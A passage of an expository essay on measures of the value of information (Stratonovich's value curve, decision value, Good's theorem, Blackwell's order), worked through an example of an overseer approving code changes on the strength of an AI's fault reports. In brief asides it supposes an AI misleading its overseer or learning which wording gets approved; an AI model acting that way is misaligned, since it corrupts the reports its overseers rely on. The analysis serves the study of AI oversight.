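Hetman also concludes that an adversary who knows no more than the user can't cause a loss. That is true only if all the states on the user's list are equally likely, since one pick is then as good as another. Suppose instead that a code change has a 0.8 probability of being sound. An AI that had never looked at it could call it faulty, and an overseer who believed this would switch to an answer with a probability of 0.2.

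### The missing losses

The main objection to Bongard's measure is that it leaves out the loss from a wrong decision. If the loss from approving a faulty change rose from 10 to 50, a calibrated overseer would reject even the cleared changes, because a 2.7% chance of losing 50 is worse than a 97.3% chance of losing 1. Report A would no longer affect any decision, but its useful information would still be 0.358 bits.

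The overseers who misread Report A show the problem more clearly. With the original losses, the overseer who takes a flag to mean "90% sure" puts the chance of a fault after a clear at 10%, just above the 9% line, and so rejects everything, as they would without a report. The overseer who trusts the report to 99.9% rejects the flagged changes and approves the cleared ones, as a calibrated overseer would. Bongard's measure gives 0.25 bits to the first overseer, whose decisions didn't change, and −0.28 bits to the second, whose decisions became as good as the report allows.

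A defender can reply that a measure based on the solver's beliefs needs no loss table, which is often a strength because the writer of an explanation may not know who will read it or what they will have to decide. The negative score also points to a real danger, the overseer's overconfidence, which the original loss table happened to hide. If a missed fault carried a loss of 100, the overseer with 99.9% trust would still approve the cleared changes and lose 2,080 per thousand changes, while rejecting everything would lose only 800.

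The reply is convincing when an explanation will serve many decisions that nobody can list in advance. It is weaker when an overseer has one decision to make and knows the losses, because there is then no reason to leave them out. Even without a loss table, someone has to choose the problem. If the problem is "Is the change faulty?", a misspelt label and a deleted customer database get the same answer, and a report that helped the overseer tell them apart would score no higher for it.

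## Stratonovich's measure: the most that a given amount of information can save

Ruslan Stratonovich measured information in Shannon's bits but also counted the losses that Bongard had left out. He asked how far expected loss can fall if a report may carry at most a given number of bits about the state. The answer is a curve that gives the largest possible saving for each number of bits.

Stratonovich was a mathematician and physicist at Moscow State University, best known for a form of calculus for random processes. He published the paper "On value of information" in 1965, at the end of two years of lecturing on information theory in the physics department. The lectures grew into a book. A full draft was ready in 1967, but only an abridged version came out, in 1975. The English edition, *Theory of Information and its Value*, followed in 2020. In the book's introduction, he compares scientific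 disciplines to trees with separate trunks and intertwined crowns. He wanted to join Shannon's theory, the theory of optimal decisions and the physics of heat.

### The value curve

Let *L*(*s*, *a*) be the loss from action *a* in state *s*. The *value curve* is

V(I) = (lowest expected loss without a report) − (lowest expected loss with any report for which I(*S*; *R*) ≤ I)

The second term covers every possible report that carries at most I bits of information, and we assume the overseer is calibrated and chooses the best action. Kamatsuka, Yoshida and colleagues (2022), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Stratonovich's Value of Information*, also define the curve in losses. Other writers use gains, which only changes the signs.

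In the worked case, the curve starts at 0, because a report with no information leaves the expected loss at 0.8. A report that carried all 0.722 bits of the state's entropy would remove that loss, so the curve ends at a saving of 0.8. In between, the curve never falls and is *concave*, meaning that each equal increase in information adds no more to the saving than the one before.

A theorem from Stratonovich's book makes the search over every conceivable report manageable. A report affects the loss only through the overseer's action, so any detail that doesn't change the action uses up bits without reducing the loss. The best report within a given bit budget therefore only recommends an action, and if there are two possible actions, two verdicts are enough. This holds when the report serves a single known decision. A reader who also wanted to repair the code would need the details.

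### How to find the best report

The derivation has five steps.

1. *The constraint.* Let P(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the AI recommends action *a* in state *s*. Choose these probabilities to minimise the expected loss Σ P(*s*) P(*a* | *s*) *L*(*s*, *a*), subject to I(*S*; *A*) ≤ I.

2. *The multiplier.* Replace the limit by a price of *T* units of loss per bit, and minimise expected loss + *T* × I(*S*; *A*). Mathematicians call *T* a Lagrange multiplier. Each price picks out one point on the curve. When bits are dear, the best report distinguishes little, and when they are cheap it distinguishes almost everything.

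3. *The exponential form.* Let Q(*a*) be the overall share of changes for which the AI recommends *a*. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. That requires *L*(*s*, *a*) + *T* log₂ [P(*a* | *s*)/Q(*a*)] to be the same for every action that the AI sometimes recommends in state *s*. Solving for the probability gives

 P(*a* | *s*) = Q(*a*) × 2^(−*L*(*s*, *a*)/*T*) / Z(*s*)

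 where Z(*s*) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that state add up to 1.

4. *Consistency.* Q(*a*) has to equal Σ P(*s*) P(*a* | *s*), yet it also appears on the right-hand side of the formula. Kamatsuka and colleagues start from a guess, compute P from Q and then Q from P, and repeat. They prove that this procedure converges to the best report, by adapting a standard algorithm from Shannon's theory.

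5. *The slope.* At the point that belongs to a price *T*, the slope of the curve is *T*. If the curve were steeper there, buying a little more information would lower the total, and if it were flatter, buying a little less would.

In physics, the same exponential formula, with energy in place of loss, gives the probability that a system at temperature *T* is in a state of given energy. Stratonovich thought the match so close that one could write "temperature" in information theory without quotation marks. For the overseer, the useful result is that mistakes in the best report are random and become exponentially rarer as their loss grows.

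### The ceiling for Report A

Report A carries 0.358 bits. At this information limit, the trade-off rate is 0.873 units of loss per bit, so each unit of loss multiplies an action's weight by 2^(−1/0.873), or 0.452. At the solution, the AI flags 36.5% of all changes and clears the other 63.5%.

- For a sound change, a clear has weight 0.635 and a flag has weight 0.365 × 0.452 = 0.165. The AI flags 0.165/0.800, or about 21%, of sound changes.
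- For a faulty change, a flag has weight 0.365 and a clear has weight 0.635 × 0.452¹⁰ = 0.00023. The AI misses about one fault in 1,600.

In a thousand changes, this report leads to about 165 needless rejections and almost no missed faults, for a loss of 166. Rejecting everything loses 800, so this report saves 0.634 per change, which is the ceiling. Report A leads to 80 needless rejections and 20 missed faults, for a loss of 280. It therefore saves 0.52 per change, about 82% of the most that its amount of information could save.

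Other points on the curve come from the same calculation:

| Budget in bits | Largest saving | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Slope (loss per bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 98% | 62% | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 99% | 42% | 1.49 |
| 0.358 | 0.63 | 99.9% | 21% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | almost 100% | 9% | 0.51 |
| 0.722 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

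The first tenth of a bit is worth nearly four times as much as the last 0.22 bits. When a report can carry only a little information, the best plan is to treat most changes as suspect and clear only those very likely to be sound. If the overseer had to incur more than 3.57 units of loss for each bit, no report would be worth having.

The curve also shows the fewest bits that could bring a given saving. A saving of 0.52 needs only 0.25 bits, so by this measure Report A is 70% efficient rather than 82%. Both percentages are correct, so anyone who quotes a report's "efficiency" should say which one they mean.

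### The same bits can save much or little

The curve puts a value on an amount of information. It does not put a value on a particular report. All four reports in the next table carry 0.358 bits, and the same calibrated overseer reads each of them:

| Report | Faulty changes flagged | Sound changes flagged | Fall in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the overseer's losses | 99.9% | 21% | 0.63 |
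| Report A | 90% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Best for the number of right verdicts | 71% | 1.3% | 0.20 |
| No false alarms | 63% | 0% | 0.06 |

A report with no false alarms that caught only 60% of faults would carry 0.335 bits but save nothing, because each cleared change would still have a 1 in 11 chance of being faulty, which is the overseer's break-even point.

The third row comes from a formula in a set of lecture slides, Belavkin's *Data, Information and its Value* (2024). Roman Belavkin, a computer scientist who co-edited the English edition of Stratonovich's book, had worked out the case of two states and two actions with Panos Pardalos and Jose Principe in 2022. They start from a *confusion matrix*, a table that sets the true states against the verdicts, and attach a gain or loss to each of its four cells. If every right verdict earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, the highest possible share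 *q* of right verdicts satisfies

H(*q*) = H(prior) − I

where H(*q*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *q* and 1 − *q*. For the overseer's prior and 0.358 bits, *q* is 93%, and Report A gets 90% right. The report that reaches 93% misses almost three faults in ten, which is why it saves so little under the overseer's own losses. There is no best way to spend 0.358 bits until someone has fixed the losses.

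Belavkin's slides use the formula to judge programs that predict whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall the next day. Whether 53% accuracy is a good result depends on how much information past prices contain about the next one. If they contain very little, 53% may be close to the highest accuracy any program could reach.

A shortfall from the ceiling is harder to interpret for an AI's report. Stratonovich's calculation assumes that the report's designer can choose any pattern of errors, which in effect means that the designer knows the state. An AI that can't distinguish some faults from sound code can't choose its errors so freely. It may be impossible to recover any of the missing 18% without better evidence about the code, so the shortfall doesn't show that Report A was badly written.

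Stratonovich also traced the opposite curve, the worst outcome possible with a given amount of information. In the code case, the worst an overseer can do without information is to approve everything, for a loss of 2 per change. An overseer with full information who approves every faulty change and rejects every sound one raises the loss to 2.8. Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, joins the two curves into an S and notes that psychologists use a similar shape to describe how people avoid risks with gains but accept them with losses. The resemblance is suggestive, but it is based on the geometry of the curves, not on an experiment.

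### Hartley's, Boltzmann's and Shannon's versions

There is more than one way to limit a report to I bits, and Stratonovich defined a value curve for each of three:

- *Hartley's version* limits the number of different reports that the AI could send to 2^I, and the state fixes which one it sends. The name is that of Ralph Hartley, who proposed a logarithmic measure of information in 1928.
- *Boltzmann's version* also lets the state fix the report, but limits the entropy of the report to I bits, so that rare reports count for less.
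- *Shannon's version*, which the calculations above use, limits only the mutual information. The AI may choose between reports partly at random.

As Belavkin explains, mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the report, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible reports. Shannon's limit is therefore the loosest and its curve the highest, followed by Boltzmann's and then Hartley's. For a single code change, a report that depends only on the state either separates faulty changes from sound ones completely or gives the overseer no information. Boltzmann's version therefore allows the full saving of 0.8 once the limit reaches 0.722 bits, and Hartley's once it reaches 1 bit. A lower limit allows no saving in either version.

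The 1965 paper has an example with more room between the extremes, which Behringer and Belavkin (2023), in *The Value of Information and Circular Settings*, retell as a story about a taxi. A passenger will appear at one of eight evenly spaced points on a circular road, each equally likely, and the driver's loss is the distance to the passenger. Without information the average distance is 2. If the driver learns which half of the circle the passenger is in, the average falls to 1. Learning the quarter reduces it to 0.5, and learning the exact point to 0. These are the Hartley values. Shannon's version does better in between:

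| Bits | Saving, Hartley's version | Saving, Shannon's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

A single yes-or-no answer cannot deliver the 1.36, which raises doubt about whether the Shannon curve describes anything a real report could do. Stratonovich's main theorem resolves this doubt by showing that the three values per decision converge when many independent decisions of the same kind are handled together. In the example, this means sending one message about a long series of passengers. Adding more points to the one circle would not close the gap.

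The corresponding case for the overseer is a single report on a thousand code changes, from an AI that knows exactly which ones are faulty. A complete list of the faults takes about 722 bits. If the AI can send only 358 bits, it and the overseer can agree beforehand on a book of 2³⁵⁸ lists, each naming about 365 suspects. The AI then picks a list that includes practically all of the 200 or so faults. The overseer rejects everything on the list, including about 165 sound changes, and loses close to 0.166 per change, as the Shannon curve predicts. No verdict in this scheme involves chance, and the list includes sound changes because a shorter message has to be less exact.

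The theorem also has a practical use. Belavkin, Pardalos and Principe (2024), in *Value of Information in the Mean-Square Case*, point out that the Hartley curve takes a lot of computation, because one has to search all the ways of dividing the states into groups. The Shannon curve needs only the exponential formula, and for large problems it gives almost the same answer.

### Rate-distortion theory and the limit on bits

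Much of this mathematics comes from Shannon's *rate-distortion theory*, which concerns compression. For example, an engineer wants to send a picture in as few bits as possible and will accept a certain average distortion in the copy. The lowest distortion for a given number of bits is the *distortion-rate function*. Kamatsuka and colleagues note that the lowest expected loss in Stratonovich's problem is the same function with loss in place of distortion. Stratonovich defined the value of information as the reduction in loss compared with having no information, extended the method to decisions of all kinds, and proved the theorem about the three versions.

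In compression, the limit on bits comes from the fixed capacity of a cable or disk. The source of an overseer's limit is less obvious. Economists who study *rational inattention* assume that people can process only so many bits, or that each bit takes effort, and Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention*, link that assumption directly to rate-distortion theory. But a report's mutual information with the state is a poor guide to the effort of reading it. A ten-page report and a one-word verdict might each carry 0.358 bits about whether the change is faulty, though the ten pages take far longer to read. The slope of the value curve is the saving per extra bit, so it can't be used as the saving per extra page.

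In work on privacy, the limit is on how much a set of data leaks about the people in it. *A Generalization of the Stratonovich's Value of Information* (2022) replaces mutual information with other measures of this leakage. The curve then shows the most useful data that an organisation could release without exceeding the limit. This may be the more natural setting, because the limit is a deliberate choice.

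### Applications in economics and forecasting

*The Value of Information in Economic Contexts* (Behringer and Belavkin, 2025) computes value curves for standard models of how people value money. The curves leave out the cost of information, so V(I) is the most that anyone should pay for I bits, and the buyer subtracts the actual cost afterwards. In one of the models, where a person's dislike of risk doesn't depend on wealth, the curves for two priors cross. The more spread-out prior makes information more valuable when there is little of it and less valuable when there is a lot. Which of two tasks would benefit more from a report may therefore depend on how informative the report is.

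Their curves are always concave, whereas the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1984 that the value of information can start flat and then rise more steeply. Behringer and Belavkin attribute the difference to the cost of information, which Radner and Stiglitz included. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in the code case, where information has no cost. Reports that are equally accurate on faulty and sound changes save nothing until their accuracy reaches about 71%, because even a cleared change is still too risky to approve. Beyond that point the saving grows. A report with 71% accuracy carries 0.089 bits, and the value curve shows that the best report carrying that much information would save about 0.25. The curve is concave because the designer can choose a different kind of report for each amount of information. If an overseer's AI improves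 gradually but keeps giving the same kind of report, the overseer may see no benefit for some time.

The paper on the mean-square case deals with estimates, such as an engineer's guess at how many hours a repair will take, instead of verdicts. The loss is the square of the error. If the unknown quantity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smallest possible typical error with I bits is σ × 2^(−I), so each bit halves it. Belavkin and colleagues compare this limit with the errors of three kinds of forecasting program, from simple regression to a small neural network, on two years of daily Bitcoin prices. The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of I. They use a formula that is exact for normally distributed data but, as they acknowledge, gives too low a figure for other data. Bitcoin's price changes are far from normal. Underestimating I makes the best possible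 performance look worse than it is.

### Fault diagnosis without the curve

Kopkin and Kobzarev's programs for diagnosing technical equipment bear Stratonovich's name but use only part of his idea. An automatic monitor, for instance on a spacecraft, measures one feature after another until it identifies which of several conditions the equipment is in. Kopkin and Kobzarev score each possible test by how much it reduces the average loss, and use the scores to choose the next test. They do not limit the number of bits or search for the best conceivable report.

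Their averages also differ from those of an overseer who chooses the best action. They suppose that someone guesses a test's outcome beforehand, at random and in proportion to the probabilities. In their example a right guess loses 0 and a wrong one loses 1, and the score of a test with two outcomes reduces to (P₁ − P₂)², where P₁ and P₂ are the outcomes' probabilities. A test that perfectly separates two equally likely conditions therefore scores 0, even though an engineer who had to name the condition would be wrong half the time without the test and never with it. In the same example, three tests would each identify the right one of the two remaining conditions, but they score 0, 0.06 and 0.18. The score is higher when a test's outcome is more predictable, which is nearly the opposite of what an engineer wants from a test.

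Kopkin and Kobzarev chose Stratonovich's measure because it accounts for losses, but they set the loss from every wrong guess to 1, so their example doesn't use that advantage. The example concerns equipment with five possible conditions and five measurable features. The resulting program has the same sequence of tests as the one that Kharkevich's measure had produced from the same data.

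## The decision-theoretic value of information

Stratonovich's curve gives the most that any report with a given number of bits could reduce expected loss. Decision theorists in the United States instead valued a particular report, without counting its bits.

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper "Information Value Theory" introduced the idea with a building firm bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The firm must decide how much to pay a spy to find out the lowest rival bid. Suppose the work would cost the firm 500, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be 900 or 1,200. Without the spy, the firm should bid just under 900, which guarantees a profit of about 400. A bid just under 1,200 would win only half the time, for an average profit of 350. With the spy, the firm can always bid just under the lowest rival bid and make an average profit of 550, so the information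 is worth 150.

Howard thought that no measure based only on probabilities could capture the value of information. Marschak's *Economics of Information Systems* (1969) quotes Howard's complaint that, by such a measure, losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for dinner carry the same information if they are equally probable. Marschak found that philosophers were coming to agree. By 1966 even Carnap was writing that a practical person who chose by semantic content alone would sometimes choose wrongly, and should look at expected utility. Howard's approach has since spread to investment analysis, clinical trials, infrastructure projects and geology, where, as Kopkin and Kobzarev note, researchers usually state the value in money.

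### Report A and perfect information

The *decision value* of a report is the expected loss of the best action without it, minus the expected loss when the overseer chooses the best action after each message:

D(*R*) = min_*a* Σ P(*s*) *L*(*s*, *a*) − Σ P(*r*) min_*a* Σ P(*s* | *r*) *L*(*s*, *a*)

Here min_*a* picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In the worked case, the best action without a report is to reject, for a loss of 0.8. With Report A:

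- After a flag, approving loses 6.92 on average and rejecting loses 0.308, so the overseer rejects.
- After a clear, approving loses 0.270 and rejecting loses 0.973, so the overseer approves.
- The average is 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.270 = 0.28.

The decision value of Report A is 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52 per change.

All of this value comes from the clears, each of which saves about 0.70. A flag saves nothing because the overseer would have rejected the flagged change anyway. The score based on shifts in probability ranked flags above clears.

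If the overseer always learned the true state, the expected loss would be zero. The *value of perfect information* is therefore 0.8, and Report A achieves 65% of it. The value of perfect information is often the most useful figure to work out first, because we can calculate it without knowing the AI's error rates. If reading a report took more than 0.8 units of an engineer's time per change, no report could be worth reading.

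The standard early treatment is Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which aimed to make utility and subjective probability usable in ordinary sampling problems, such as deciding how many items from a batch to inspect. It treats the cost of sampling separately, so one can calculate the value of the evidence first and then subtract the cost.

The same method shows when a second opinion is worth having. Suppose another AI has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the first AI has flagged a change, the second report is worth nothing, because even if it cleared the change, the probability of a fault would only fall back to 0.2, and the overseer would still reject. The second report is useful when the first AI has cleared the change. Of a thousand changes, the first AI clears 740, and approving them all loses 200. A second AI would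 flag 90 of these, and rejecting those 90 would cut the loss to 92, a saving of 0.146 per cleared change. So the overseer should ask for a second opinion only on changes the first AI cleared, and only if the effort of reading one counts as a loss of less than 0.146. If the second AI always repeated the first one's mistakes, its report would save nothing.

### Why free evidence can't hurt a calibrated overseer

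The decision value of a report is never negative. Let *a*₀ be the best action without the report. After any message *r*, the best action is at least as good as *a*₀:

min_*a* Σ P(*s*) P(*r* | *s*) *L*(*s*, *a*) ≤ Σ P(*s*) P(*r* | *s*) *L*(*s*, *a*₀)

Summing this inequality over all messages gives the expected loss with the report on the left. On the right, the probabilities P(*r* | *s*) add up to 1 for each state, which leaves the expected loss of *a*₀ without the report. The report therefore cannot increase the expected loss. Intuitively, this is because the overseer can always ignore it. The report's value is zero exactly when *a*₀ is still a best action after every message.

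In a 1967 note, the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who use more evidence can expect to choose better. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. On one view of probability, a horse's chance of winning given only its jockey's name is just as correct as its chance given everything known about the race.

Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version in the 1920s but left it unpublished, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, adds a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. She gave two arguments about repeated bets. In one, the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and the better-informed bettor wins at least as much as the other. In the other argument, the probabilities need not match, and the better-informed bettor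 only expects to win at least as much. Similarly, an overseer who follows Bayes' rule will expect to gain from a report, but that expectation is accurate only if the overseer's probabilities are calibrated.

The proof relies on four assumptions. The philosopher Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out several of them, with some odd counterexamples.

- *Known error rates.* The overseer updates with the report's true error rates. If the AI came to miss more than 36% of faults and the overseer went on approving whatever it cleared, the overseer would do worse than with no report.
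- *Free processing.* Reading the report and working out the posteriors take no time or effort.
- *Best response.* The overseer then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and picks the worst action.
- *A fixed report.* Neither the error rates nor the share of faulty changes depends on what the overseer does with the report. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. An AI that learned which wording gets approved could break this assumption too.

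A report can have decision value without containing a new fact. Paul Graves extended Good's theorem to evidence that makes something more probable without making it certain, and Skyrms extended it to changes of mind that come from thinking a problem through. The overseer only has to trust the process, meaning that their current probability for a claim, given that they will later assign it 0.8, is 0.8. An explanation that follows logically from the code can therefore have decision value, even though Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory assigns it no information. Suppose a reviewer expects a one-in-four chance that an explanation will raise the probability of a fault to 0.8, and expects it to rule a fault out otherwise. The expected loss falls from 0.8 to 0.05, so the explanation is worth 0.75.

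The theorem also depends on which theory of rational choice is assumed. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, people judge an action partly by what it is a sign of, including things it doesn't cause. Suppose a thousand dollars lies beside a closed box, and a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the box only if it expected you to take the box alone. A follower of Jeffrey takes only the box, since doing so is a sign that the million is there. Skyrms shows that the same person would turn down a free look inside, because after looking they would take everything whatever they saw, and that would be a sign that the box was empty. Most decision analysts follow Savage, whose theory avoids this problem by keeping states separate from actions.

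### Informative reports that are worth nothing

Marschak distinguishes *null* reports, in which each message has the same probability in every state, from *useless* ones, which don't lower the expected loss. All null reports are useless, but a useless report may still carry a lot of information.

For the overseer in the worked case, let *f* be the share of faulty changes that the AI flags and *g* the share of sound ones. If *f* is at least as large as *g*, the decision value is

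D = max[0, 0.8(1 − *g*) − 2(1 − *f*)]

The term with *g* is the saving from approving sound changes, and the term with *f* is the loss from missed faults. For Report A the formula gives 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. If the loss exceeds the saving, the overseer goes back to rejecting everything and the report's value is zero.

Of the reports that save this overseer nothing, the most informative catches 60% of faults with no false alarms. It provides 0.335 bits, which is 46% of the information needed to determine the state. A flagged change is certain to be faulty, but the overseer would have rejected it without the report.

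Whether a report is useless also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the overseer can order a thorough test that always reveals the state, at a loss of 0.5. Without a report, the overseer now tests every change. Report A still leads to a loss of 0.28, but its value drops from 0.52 to 0.22 because the test can partly replace it. The report that catches 60% of faults without false alarms becomes worth 0.06, since the overseer can reject the flagged changes without testing them. A manager who introduces such a test would therefore have to re-evaluate the AI's reports.

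### Blackwell's theorem

The value of a report depends heavily on the decision it informs, but the American statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when one report is better than another for everybody.

Suppose someone passes on the AI's verdicts but changes one flag in ten, chosen at random, to a clear. The overseer now sees flags on 81% of faulty changes and 9% of sound ones. The altered report has fewer false alarms than Report A, but the value falls from 0.52 to 0.35. No other set of losses would make the altered report better than Report A, because the dropped flags were chosen without regard to whether the changes were sound.

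Statisticians call this kind of damage *garbling*. Report *Y* is a garbling of report *X* if

P(*y* | *s*) = Σ P(*x* | *s*) G(*x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over the messages *x*, and G(*x*, *y*) is the chance that message *x* turns into message *y*. This chance must be the same in every state. Someone who dropped only the false alarms would not be garbling the report, because they would have to know which changes were sound.

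By Blackwell's theorem, *X* is at least as good as *Y* for every prior, every set of actions and every table of losses if and only if *Y* is a garbling of *X*. This ranking is called the *Blackwell order*.

If *Y* is a garbling of *X*, then *X* is at least as good in every decision, because an overseer who has *X* can garble it privately and act on the result. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) uses a game to prove the converse, which is harder. One player chooses losses and a way of acting on *Y*, trying to show that *Y* is better. The opponent chooses a garbling of *X*, trying to do at least as well. If *X* is at least as good in every decision, an opponent who knows the first player's choice can match it. By a standard result about such games, a single garbling then works against every choice. If this garbled report gave some message more often than *Y* in some state, the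 first player could attach a loss to exactly that combination and win. The garbled report must therefore give each message exactly as often as *Y* does in every state, so *Y* is a garbling of *X*.

The theorem took a few years to complete. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, credits the definition in terms of decisions to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, and proves that garbling a report never makes it more useful for decisions. He could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein proved it for reports with finitely many messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that limit. The result is called the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem after all three. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, gives a shorter proof.

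With two states and two verdicts, one report ranks above another if the other's two posteriors fall within the range between its own, endpoints included. Report A's posteriors are 0.027 and 0.692. The version with dropped flags has posteriors of 0.050 and 0.692, so it ranks below Report A.

Most pairs of reports fail this test in both directions. Stratonovich's approach produced several reports that all carry 0.358 bits, and none of them ranks above another. The choice between them depends on the losses:

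| Report with 0.358 bits | Value if a missed fault loses 10 | Value if a missed fault loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the original losses | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Report A | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| No false alarms, 63% of faults flagged | 0.06 | 0.13 |

When both errors are equally bad, the order of the three reports reverses.

A report that ranks above another in the Blackwell order, meaning that it is at least as good for every decision, also carries at least as many bits, because mutual information is itself the value of a report for one particular decision. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes this decision, in which the overseer states a probability and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. A report with more bits may still be worse for a given overseer. Pruss (2025) describes a similar link for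 all *proper scoring rules*, which score forecasts so that honest probabilities get the best average score. A report that does at least as well under all of them is also at least as good in Blackwell's sense.

With more than two states, the order ranks even fewer pairs of reports. Suppose a change may be sound, slightly faulty or seriously faulty, each with a probability of one third. One AI never flags sound changes, flags half of the slight faults and flags all the serious ones. Another flags 49%, 50% and 52% of the three kinds respectively, which is close to tossing a coin. The order does not rank the first AI's report higher, though it seems obvious that it should. Whatever the first AI reports, the probability of a slight fault stays at exactly one third, while the second AI's verdicts move it by a fraction of a percentage point. The near-random report is therefore better for a finely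 balanced decision that depends only on whether the fault is slight. Blackwell used an example of this kind to show how strict the order is.

The order can still settle practical questions. Blackwell considers a statistician who knows how common each of two characteristics is and wants to find out whether they are independent or overlap at some other specified rate. For code changes, the characteristics might be "touches the payment system" and "caused an outage". The statistician can sample from changes that touch the payment system, changes that don't, changes that caused an outage, or changes that didn't. Sampling from the rarest of these four groups is best for every decision that depends on the answer, so people can choose the sample without first agreeing on the losses.

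### Where the value curve fits in

Stratonovich's value curve gives the highest of these decision values for each amount of information, and it ends at the value of perfect information. A badly matched report can have any value below the curve. At 0.335 bits, for example, the value can be anything from zero to about 0.6.

An overseer can use decision value to decide whether to read this AI's report, while a designer can use the curve to find how much better another report with the same number of bits could be, provided the AI can produce it.

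Perevalov and Grace (2013), in *Towards the full information chain theory*, try to account for that last condition. In their model, a decision-maker asks a source questions whose difficulty depends on the source. They look for the lowest loss achievable at each level of difficulty. The result resembles Stratonovich's curve, but two sources can have different curves for the same decision. This model seems closer to the overseer's position, since an AI may find it easy to say whether the tests pass and hard to say whether the design is sound. Someone would still have to measure those difficulties, which is probably harder than counting an AI's errors.

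### The overseer has to supply a prior and a loss table

The standing objection to decision value is that few overseers have the numbers needed to calculate it. They would have to know, for example, that a missed fault is exactly ten times as bad as a needless rejection, and that one change in five is faulty.

Often nobody needs to be exact. As Marschak's analysis of two actions shows, the prior and the losses matter only through two products. In the worked case these are 0.2 × 10 = 2 for missed faults and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for needless rejections. To choose between two reports, the overseer needs only the ratio of the products, which is 2.5. Report A is at least as good as the report with no false alarms whenever this ratio is above 0.37. Now suppose the overseer knows only that between 10% and 40% of changes are faulty, and that a missed fault is between 5 and 20 times as bad as a needless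 rejection. The ratio then lies somewhere between 0.56 and 13, so Report A is the safe choice throughout. (Above a ratio of 9, both reports are useless.)

An overseer who refuses to name any losses still assumes them in each decision, and writing them down at least lets colleagues argue about them. For example, someone who approves changes with a 5% chance of a fault and rejects those with a 15% chance is acting as if a missed fault were between about 6 and 19 times as bad as a needless rejection.

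This reply is much less convincing when the plausible range is very wide. If an AI is changing a system that has never failed, nobody has a frequency to use as a prior, and estimates of the harm may differ by a factor of a thousand. Sometimes one report ranks above the other in Blackwell's order, and then these numbers don't affect the ranking. Otherwise the ranking can reverse within the range, and the calculation can only show which disagreement the ranking depends on.

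Comparing reports on different tasks is harder still, because *value* can mean the rise in expected utility or the most that someone would pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that, for a person with a standard kind of risk aversion, these two measures rank information the same way within a single decision but can rank it differently across decisions. An overseer who adds up losses avoids the problem, provided that one unit of loss means the same thing in both tasks. To find out whether better reports would help its security reviewers more than its designers, a company would first have to settle whether a unit of loss means the same thing for both groups.

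## Valuing AI explanations by the decisions they improve

Decision value measures what a report is worth to an ideal reader, who draws every correct conclusion from it and acts accordingly. People usually design explanations of AI for readers who would otherwise miss something. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and other computer scientists at Northwestern University and the University of California, San Diego, have extended the decision-theoretic measure to cover such readers.

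Researchers in explainable AI develop ways of showing why a model gave a certain output, such as highlighting the words that affected it most. They often test an explanation for "fidelity", meaning how closely it matches what the model does, or ask people whether they find it intuitive. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, argue that an explanation can pass such tests without helping anyone do anything. In the revised version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) call these tests proxies that are only weakly tied to what explanations are for. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* makes a similar criticism, based on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, who often generate explanations and then discard them.

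As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues propose naming a decision that the explanation should improve, with its states, actions and scores. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not, while not ordering one scores −10 in either case. With these scores, the doctor should order the biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 90%. An explanation that raised the doctor's estimate from 30% to 60% would be worth nothing for this decision, even if it felt illuminating, because the doctor still should not order the biopsy.

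### Theoretic, complementary and behavioural value

Let R(*V*) be the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who has seen the information *V*. In the worked case, the score is the negative of the loss, so R is −0.8 with no information and −0.28 with Report A. Let *X* be the AI's input (here, the code change), *Z* the explanation or report, and *H* the verdict the overseer reaches without help.

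Suppose that an overseer who inspects the code alone rejects 80% of faulty changes and 30% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The overseer's loss is then 0.64 per change. Suppose also that an ideal reader of the code could always tell whether it was faulty. The measures come out as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(*X*) − R(no information) | 0.80 |
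| Decision value of Report A | R(*Z*) − R(no information) | 0.52 |
| Potential complementary value | R(*X*) − R(*H*) | 0.64 |
| Complementary value of Report A | R(*H*, *Z*) − R(*H*) | 0.36 |
| Behavioural value | B(with *Z*) − B(without *Z*) | depends on the overseers |

B is the average score that real people achieve.

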